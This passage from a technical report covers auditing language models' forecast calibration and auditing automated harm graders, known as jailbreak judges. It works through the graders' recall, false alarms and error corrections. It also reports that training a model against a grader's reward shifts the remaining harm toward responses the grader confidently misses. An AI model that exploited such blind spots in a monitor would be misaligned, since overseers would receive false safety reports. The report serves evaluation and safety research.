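| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
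| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 |

The further training lowered the Skew in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. It therefore seems to affect the direction of the lean in a way that depends on the developer's method. It doesn't reliably bring the Skew closer to zero, as the smallest Qwen model shows. The evidence is limited because models from one family share much of their training, so the five Qwen pairs are not five independent tests. Also, the base versions of the two larger Llama models gave a readable answer only about 60% of the time, and the Mistral base model 11%.

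The scenarios have plausible probabilities between 20 and 80%, so the benchmark doesn't show how models treat rare events. An auditor could avoid this limit and the lack of outcomes by asking a model for both probabilities on real questions and waiting until the outcomes are known. The gaps on the two wordings would then show separately whether the model leans towards "yes" and whether it favours good news.

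One-word answers can lean the other way. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, which found a lean towards "no", asked five models to classify legal texts. In English, rewording a neutral choice between two labels as a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers for the second label, which became "no", by 31 to 203%. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. Llama 3.3-70B leaned towards "no" in the English test but had a Skew of +13.1 on OptimismBench, so the direction of bias found with one format may not hold for another.

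### Forecasts of scientific results

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found bias in both directions among six models. They turned 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026 into forecasting questions. Some asked whether a method would achieve a stated result by a certain date. For those with the answer "no", they altered the result so that the published work no longer supported it.

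GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 favoured "yes", DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced, and the other three models, including GPT-4o, favoured "no". All six were right only about half the time on questions about work published after their training data ended. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time, but that figure reflects how many altered questions the researchers kept, not how often scientific predictions fail.

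In one example, GPT-5.4 had to predict whether a new kind of opioid drug would strengthen pain relief in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. It wrongly answered "no", reasoning that such a specific finding was unlikely by the deadline. It then wrongly answered "yes" to an altered version in which the drug did not strengthen pain relief. A model that favours "yes" overall can therefore still miss a real advance.

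GPT-4o leans towards "no" here, but it overpredicted by 11.8 points on Metaculus questions. The two tests differ in subject, wording and form of answer, and it is unclear which of these differences matters. Even so, a correction fitted to GPT-4o's forecasts of world events could make its forecasts of scientific results worse.

The models also predicted dates for results that had already appeared, and all six tended to predict dates that were too late. The median error ranged from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues interpret this as excessive caution about the pace of science, but testing only results that had already appeared would produce much the same pattern even if the models weren't too cautious. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that each of 100 discoveries is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years, and predicts year five for all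 of them. After two years, about 20 have happened, on average after one year, so judged on those 20 alone the forecaster appears to be four years too late. Lehmann's bias towards surprisingly early events works in the same way. To measure the lateness fairly, the researchers would also need discoveries that seemed just as likely but haven't happened yet.

Newer models underpredicted in a different scientific task. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* gave models evidence about scientific hypotheses, half of which turned out to have support. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 usually ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones, but their probabilities were too low, so their Brier scores were not significantly better than those from always answering 50%. The paper calls the models underconfident, but their low average probability indicates a lean towards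 "no". Because half the hypotheses had support, hedging towards 50% would not have made the average too low. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration somewhat.

### Differences between subjects and question sources

Spiro divided part of the Metaculus set by subject and averaged the three models' errors. The table compares these averages with the Metaculus crowd's errors on questions that resolved before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

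| Subject | Questions | Models' gap (points) | Crowd's gap, before (points) | Crowd's gap, after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 109 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Economics | 31 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Health | 40 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | 46 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 24 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

The table is better evidence that the models overpredict in general than that they do so more in some subjects than in others. They overpredicted in all five subjects, most of all in technology. If the errors varied as much within each subject as they did overall, the 95% interval is about +10 to +40 points for technology and about zero to +15 for geopolitics. These intervals overlap, and technology attracts attention only because it is the most extreme of the five subjects.

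Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from people, because the models' gaps resembled the crowd's gaps from before ChatGPT. But the models and the crowd were scored against the same outcomes, which could also explain much of the resemblance. If, by chance, unusually few of the 16 earlier technology questions resolved "yes", both sets of technology forecasts would look too high. The crowd's later gaps come from even fewer questions, six on health and eight on technology.

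*CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared calibration across question sources. When asked directly for probabilities, GPT-4o-mini had an ECE of 15.0 points on AI-Futures, a set of questions about AI, and between 20.0 and 22.3 on three other sets. These differences are hard to interpret because the reported accuracies suggest about 128 questions in each set, and with ten equally filled bins even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average an ECE of roughly 9 points. The prompt mattered as much as the source. Asking the model to reason step by step cut its ECE on Metaculus questions from 22.3 to 14.2 points but raised it slightly on another set. Since ECE has no sign, none of these figures shows whether the model's forecasts were too high or too low.

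An auditor who suspects that a bias varies by source should report each source's signed gap, the interval for that gap, and the share of the source's questions that resolved "yes". The share is needed because hedging alone can make the gaps differ between sources.

### Forecasts of AI capabilities

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) used a binned audit to test an AI model's forecasts about its own mathematical ability and found a very large bias. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each in August 2026 and worked on them until 1 September. The researchers then excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or they were badly stated.

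| Forecast | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Solved | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | +48 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | +57 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | +55 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | +45 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | +90 |
| **All** | **87** | **61.7%** | **10.3%** | **+51** |

The forecasts implied about 54 solutions, but the model found nine, all with computer-checked proofs. Some of the conjectures were closely related, and five of the nine solutions came from two groups of linked problems. Even if the 87 forecasts carried only as much information as ten independent ones, chance would explain a gap of at most about 29 points, using a 95% interval. The exclusions also made little difference, because the gap on all 100 conjectures was +49 points.

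In this table, only about 5% of the events forecast at 52.5% happened, so the forecasts in the upper half of the scale were too high in the one-sided sense. Khaitan and colleagues call the model overconfident, but if its only fault were making forecasts too far from 50%, at least half of those events would have happened. The record doesn't show whether the model would also overpredict below 50%, because the model kept only conjectures it forecast it would probably solve. Choosing its own problems may also have widened the gap between forecasts and outcomes, since a model with noisy estimates tends to pick the problems it has overestimated most.

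The forecasts still contained useful information, since the model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it put at 75% or higher but 5 of the other 70. Lowering every forecast by about 2.8 in log-odds would make the expected number of solutions match the actual number while keeping the forecasts in the same order. It would turn 52% into about 6% and 82% into about 23%. Anyone applying this correction to new problems would need to select them the same way and spend similar effort on them, because the success rate depends on both.

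Forecasts can also underestimate the pace of AI progress. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents, was 79.6%. Wu and colleagues asked their models when it would reach 83%. The best score passed 83% in May, earlier than any of their models had predicted. This is a single milestone, and the milestones that arrive early are the first that anyone can check, so early checks will tend to find forecasts that were too slow.

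*Strangers to Themselves (2026)* compared AI models' predicted and actual behaviour in evaluations. One method predicted a model's results from what other models said about themselves. Across 93 model-evaluation pairs, its predictions were 19 points too low on average, with an average absolute error of 23 points, so most of the error was in one direction. Predictions based on the other models' actual behaviour were only 1 point too low on average. A high rate is good in some evaluations and bad in others, so this bias doesn't by itself mean that the models understated their faults.

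### Conflict, outbreaks and AI incidents

A model that overpredicts its own mathematical successes may still underpredict wars, epidemics or accidents involving AI. Spiro's geopolitics and health categories come closest to these events, and both had positive gaps, but the categories are broad, and the models were older and had no access to news. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* includes questions based on ACLED, a database of armed conflict, but its main measure is the improvement in Brier score, which doesn't distinguish overprediction from underprediction.

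A separate audit of such events needs more questions when the bias is smaller. If the forecasts average around 20%, the pooled test needs about 85 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as GPT-4o's 11.8 points, using a two-sided threshold of 0.05. A 5-point gap needs about 470. For rare incidents, it takes about 800 forecasts to show that events forecast at 1% happen 2% of the time, even with a one-sided test.

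These questions should come from many conflicts, outbreaks and companies, so that their outcomes are as independent as possible. Asking the model about each event in one conversation and about its opposite in another would distinguish a lean towards "yes" from hedging.

A company may discover or disclose an AI incident months after it happened. An auditor who records "no" as soon as the deadline passes will miss those incidents and make the forecasts look too high. The protocol should therefore set a waiting period after the deadline and state whether an incident is dated by when it happened or when it became public.

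## Auditing automated graders of harmful outputs and incidents

Safety tests of a language model can produce more outputs than people have time to read, so developers often use a second model to decide which ones are harmful. Such a model, called a grader or judge, can also read news and incident reports and record whether a forecast event happened. If a grader flags too many or too few cases, the reported rate of harm will be wrong, and so will any audit of forecasts that uses its recorded outcomes.

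### Graders as forecasters

A grader that gives a probability of harm is forecasting whether a trusted person would label the output harmful. An auditor can bin the scores, calculate the signed gap in each bin between the average score and the fraction of outputs labeled harmful, and test those gaps as they would for any other forecasts.

A yes/no grader has only two bins, with forecasts of 100% and 0%. The first can only be too high and the second only too low, so the overall direction depends on whether false alarms outnumber misses. Researchers usually report these errors as recall, the share of truly harmful outputs that the grader flags, and precision, the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful. If the grader correctly flags C outputs, then

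recall = C / number truly harmful

precision = C / number flagged

Dividing the first by the second cancels C:

recall / precision = number flagged / number truly harmful = reported rate / true rate

A ratio above 1 means the grader overcounts harm. Many papers report only the F1 score, which combines recall and precision into one number. Swapping the values of recall and precision leaves F1 unchanged, so F1 can't show whether a grader overcounts or undercounts harm.

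*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four graders with the majority verdict of three people on 596 outputs. The published figures imply that people judged about 270 of the outputs harmful.

| Grader | Recall | Precision | Flagged as harmful | Reported / true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.974 | 0.835 | 315 | 1.17 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.648 | 0.810 | 216 | 0.80 |
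| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.174 | 0.940 | 50 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.059 | 0.889 | 18 | 0.07 |

The classifier, a model trained for this task, overcounts harm by about 17%. Qwen2.5-7B, a general chat model given short instructions, is more precise but reports under a fifth of the harm. A developer who switched from the classifier to Qwen2.5-7B would see reported harm fall by 84% with no change in the outputs. The three chat models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions.

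### Stronger graders

More capable graders also make large errors. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) had two models grade 1,250 prompts and their responses for four kinds of harm, which gave 5,000 verdicts on the prompts and 5,000 on the responses to compare with human labels. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 1,000 responses, half of which the dataset labels harmful.

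| Grader | Graded text | Recall | Precision | Reported / true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Prompts, Hu and colleagues | 0.917 | 0.820 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | Responses, Hu and colleagues | 0.479 | 0.231 | 2.07 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Prompts, Hu and colleagues | 0.863 | 0.769 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Responses, Hu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.388 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | Responses, Huang and colleagues | 0.996 | 0.706 | 1.41 |
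| Gemini 3 Pro | Responses, Huang and colleagues | 0.994 | 0.717 | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Responses, Huang and colleagues | 0.964 | 0.663 | 1.45 |

GPT-5 reported 303 cases of harm in Hu and colleagues' responses, where people had found 146. It raised 233 false alarms and missed 76 cases. Its accuracy was 93%, but a grader that never flagged anything would have scored 97%.

GPT-5's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items it flagged, was about 4% on the prompts and 5% on the responses. The overcount was much worse on the responses mainly because only 3% of them were labeled harmful, compared with 17% of the prompts. When nearly everything is harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. The ratio of recall to precision therefore applies only to outputs with a similar rate of harm. An auditor who wants to reuse a grader's error rates elsewhere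 should record its recall and false-alarm rate.

The direction of the bias also varies between models on the same task. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judgements about human rights violations, ChatGPT had more false alarms than misses, while Grok, Gemini and Fanar did the opposite. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by up to twenty to one. Its safety filter also blocked it from grading many of the responses that contained violations, so excluding its refusals would make violations look even rarer.

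Published error rates are easy to misread because their denominators differ. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked its grader on 270 responses and reported a false negative rate of 9.6%, which is 26 misses divided by all 270 responses. The grader missed about 13% of the harmful responses. Only 10 false alarms offset the 26 misses, so it undercounted harmful responses by about 8%.

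### What a low calibration error can hide

Jev, a commercial grader, estimates the probability that a response is harmful. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, compared its probabilities with human labels on 1,609 responses, 267 of them harmful, and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 1.4 points. They counted probabilities below 7% as confident "safe" verdicts and those of 93% or more as confident "harmful" verdicts. All 30 errors among the confident verdicts were harmful responses graded as safe.

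Lee and colleagues describe these errors as one-sided, but a calibrated grader could produce the same pattern. Their figures imply that between 2 and 3% of the confidently passed responses were harmful. Jev underpredicted harm if its scores for those responses averaged 1%, and overpredicted it if they averaged 5%. Either way, 11% of the harmful responses would pass without a second check in the many systems that send only uncertain cases to a stronger grader.

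Stronger graders may miss the same harmful responses. In a separate human audit, Lee and colleagues found ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten. An auditor who treated either model's labels as correct would have concluded that Jev had missed almost nothing.

Huang and colleagues built ProbGuard, which estimates from the first few tokens of a response how likely the full response is to be unsafe. To evaluate it, they generated 16 continuations of each unfinished response and had a grader called CalibEval label them. They then sorted the risk scores into ten equal-width bins and used the share of continuations labelled unsafe as the observed frequency. After ten tokens from Qwen3-8B, ProbGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.5 points on one dataset, compared with 9.8 for the best alternative.

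This figure doesn't show whether the remaining errors are too high or too low, and the target came from CalibEval, not from people. On the 1,000 responses described above, CalibEval flagged 94.4% of the harmful ones and 5.8% of the harmless ones, so its misses and false alarms almost cancelled out. If only 5% of responses were harmful, it would flag about 10% at the same error rates. A risk score that matched CalibEval perfectly would then be about twice as high as it should be.

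### Groups with opposite errors

A pooled gap near zero can hide large errors within groups. The gap here is a model's confidence in its answer minus its accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested Laya, a model that answers questions about short texts such as support tickets. Laya isn't a harm grader, and another language model wrote and labelled the test items.

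| Question type | Items | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of 11 or more options | 270 | +22.5 |
| Choice of 3–5 options | 681 | −5.4 |
| Rating on a scale | 89 | +8.3 |
| Yes or no | 25 | −11.7 |
| **All** | **1,065** | **+2.7** |

Only the first two gaps were clearly larger than chance would explain. Temperature scaling with a single constant for all questions raised the ECE from 7.3 to 17.3 points, because the first group needed less extreme probabilities and the second needed more extreme ones. Using a separate constant for each group lowered the ECE to 3.9 points. The separate constants worked less well on new kinds of text. When Khan and Misri held out each of their seven test sets in turn and fitted the constants on the other six, calibration became worse on two of the held-out sets.

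Harm graders have similar differences between groups. Hu and colleagues found that most of GPT-5's false alarms on responses concerned violence, while its misses most often concerned sexual content. Lowering every score would reduce the false alarms about violence but increase the misses on sexual content. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, also found that graders' disagreement with its reference labels varied by type of harm.

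Group-wise calibration, or multicalibration, requires the signed gap to be small in every score bin of every group. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the groups, such as types of harm, languages, response lengths and the models that wrote the responses.
2. Calculate the signed gap for every combination of group and score bin.
3. Find the largest gap and subtract it from the scores in that combination.
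4. Recalculate all the gaps and repeat until they are small, then check the result on new human labels.

The repetition is necessary because groups overlap. Lowering the scores of responses about violence also lowers some Spanish responses' scores, which may have been accurate before.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applied a version of this idea to graders that choose the better of two answers. These graders can favour an answer for its position, its length or the family of models that wrote it. When the groups were not specified, the method cut the typical calibration error by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family, and accuracy rose by almost 5 points on average. Specifying the groups reduced the errors further. According to the paper, its guarantees are weaker for rare groups. Ten groups with five bins each make 50 combinations, and each needs enough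 labels to distinguish a real gap from chance.

### When the grader also records the outcomes

Checking thousands of forecasts of AI incidents by hand is slow, so an auditor may have a grader search for reports and record whether each incident happened. The grader's errors then become errors in the outcomes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for the rate that such a grader reports:

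recorded rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose the grader misses 10% of real incidents and wrongly records an incident in 2% of the cases where none happened. If the true rate is 1%, the recorded rate will be about 2.9%, with 0.9% from real incidents and almost 2% from false alarms. The table shows the apparent gap for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

| Forecast and true rate | Recorded rate | Apparent signed gap (points) |
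|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | −1.9 |
| 5% | 6.4% | −1.4 |
| 20% | 19.6% | +0.4 |
| 50% | 46.0% | +4.0 |
| 90% | 81.2% | +8.8 |

The forecaster seems to underpredict rare incidents and overpredict common ones. False alarms and misses balance when the true rate is about 17%. Across the whole range, the forecasts look too extreme, so an auditor might move them all towards 50% for no good reason.

More data makes this problem worse. With 1,000 independent forecasts of 1%, the record would contain about 29 incidents instead of 10, and the pooled gap test would give a z-score of about −6. An auditor who then fitted an intercept would almost triple forecasts that were already right. A forecaster who said 2.9% every time would pass the test while overstating the risk almost threefold.

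The formula assumes that the grader's errors don't depend on the forecast. They might if the same model both forecasts and grades, because a model that assigns a high probability to an incident may also be more likely to count an ambiguous report as confirmation. The forecasts would then look more accurate than they are.

If the error rates are known, the auditor can solve the formula for the true rate:

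true rate = (recorded rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both derive it for language-model graders. In the example, (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) recovers the true rate of 1%.

When events are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the estimated false-alarm rate. If the auditor estimates that rate at 3% instead of 2%, the corrected rate is negative. Even an estimate based on 1,000 incidents that people have confirmed did not happen leaves a 95% interval of about 0 to 2% for the true event rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of systems that recommend products and films, had only three labels for estimating one of the grader's error rates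 on a film dataset, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### Labelling a sample from every bin

Human labels from every score bin are the best remedy, including the bins where the grader found almost no risk. Here is an invented audit of 10,000 outputs in which people have time to label 600, chosen at random within each bin:

| Score | Outputs | Mean score | Labelled | Harmful among labelled | Estimated harmful in bin |
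|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 9,000 | 2% | 300 | 3 | 90 |
| 10–50% | 600 | 25% | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 50–90% | 200 | 70% | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 90–100% | 200 | 97% | 100 | 90 | 180 |
| **All** | **10,000** | **6.6%** | **600** | **163** | **490** |

The last column multiplies the harmful share of each labelled sample by the number of outputs in the bin. The estimated total is 490 harmful outputs, or 4.9% of all outputs. Without this weighting, the auditor would report 163 out of 600, or 27%, because high-scoring outputs are heavily overrepresented in the sample. Labelling only outputs with scores above 50% would miss the estimated 210 harmful outputs in the two lower bins.

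The scores average 6.6%, which overpredicts harm by 1.7 percentage points. But if a developer counts every score above 50% as a "yes", the total is 400 harmful outputs, which is 18% too low. The same grader can therefore overestimate or underestimate harm, depending on how people use its scores.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the lowest bin. Three harmful outputs among 300 are compatible with a true share of 0.2 to 2.9%, or about 20 to 260 harmful outputs in the bin. If the shares in the table are roughly right, using about 415 of the 600 labels in this bin would give the most precise total.

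In the audit by Lee and colleagues, people found two harmful responses among 98 that both Jev and a second grader, Qwen3Guard, had labeled safe. Only 15 of the 98 were refusals, but refusals made up 94.5% of the responses in the full set that both graders had labeled safe. Weighting the sample to account for this difference lowered the harmful share from 2% to 0.1%.

If the labelled outputs are a simple random sample of the full set, the auditor can instead measure the grader's signed gap on the sample and subtract it from the grader's average over all outputs. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) used a version of it to measure the relevance of search results. Adding 3,000 model-labelled queries to 30 human-labelled ones cut the standard error from 4.5 to 3.7 points. The method corrects the grader's bias, but it can't replace many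 human labels if the grader's individual errors are large.

An audit of recorded forecast outcomes should check a sample of both "yes" and "no" outcomes by hand in each forecast bin. In the earlier example, the grader would record about 29 incidents for 1,000 forecasts of 1%. About 20 of these would be false alarms, and it would miss only one incident among the other 971 forecasts, so checking all 29 would remove most of the error. For 1,000 forecasts of 50%, it would miss about 50 incidents and raise only 10 false alarms, so checking the "no" outcomes would matter more.

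### When people disagree

Human labels are less reliable when people disagree about what counts as harmful. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The two annotators in Lee and colleagues' audit had a kappa of 0.21, compared with 0.69 in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*.

When annotators often disagree, the result can depend on how their disagreements are settled. Lee and colleagues had people label 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged. One designated annotator settled most disagreements, and 13% of the responses ended up labelled harmful. The share would have been 33% if a harmful label from either annotator had been enough, and zero if both had been required. An auditor should report the signed gap under each rule. Alternatively, the auditor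 can define the event as a randomly chosen annotator labelling the output harmful, so that an output on which two annotators disagree counts as half an event.

Annotators should also work without seeing the grader's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the verdict, which could have biased annotators towards agreeing with it. The paper's test for this effect had only a 35% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points.

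### When the grader or the graded model changes

A grader's error rates can change when a different model produces the outputs. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to grade an AI agent on 855 tasks, first without a memory of earlier work and then with one. A person checked all the verdicts.

| Agent | Flagged as unsafe | Truly unsafe | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
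| Without memory | 114 | 83 | 95% | 5% |
| With memory | 287 | 177 | 99% | 17% |

Memory did make the agent less safe, but the grader reported 173 additional unsafe responses when there were only 94. Correcting the second count with the error rates from the first would barely help, because it would give about 274 unsafe responses instead of 177.

Fiedler found that correcting two models' scores with the same grader error rates can reverse the comparison between them. In one test on biology questions, the grader told right answers from wrong ones much more accurately for one model than for the other. The shared correction indicated with high confidence that the better model was worse.

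The overcount can also grow while the grader's false-alarm rate falls. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a grader of hate speech had a false-alarm rate of about 18% on older models' outputs and 9% on newer ones, with the same recall. But hate speech was much rarer in the newer outputs, so the overcount rose from 12% to 17%.

Training a model against a grader changes the outputs in a more troublesome way, because it removes the kinds of harm that the grader detects. Lee and colleagues trained models using Jev's probabilities as the reward. In one run, the harmful responses that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.5 to 0.5% of responses to harmful prompts, but their share of all remaining harm rose from 14 to 18%. When the reward was a yes or no, such responses rose in both runs, from 2.4 to 3.9% and from 2.0 to 3.7%. These figures define harm by Qwen3Guard's verdicts, which the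 human audit suggested greatly overstate how much harm Jev misses, though it didn't test the change over time. A recall measured before training may therefore be too high for the trained model.

A new version of the grader is easier to check than a new version of the graded model, because the auditor can run it on outputs people have already labelled. When Jev's developer released an update, Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 responses for 14 cents. At least 98% of the verdicts in each dataset stayed the same, and confident misses fell from 30 to 29. When the graded model changes, the auditor needs new human labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that enlarging an old labelled sample narrows the interval but doesn't make the sample representative of the new outputs.
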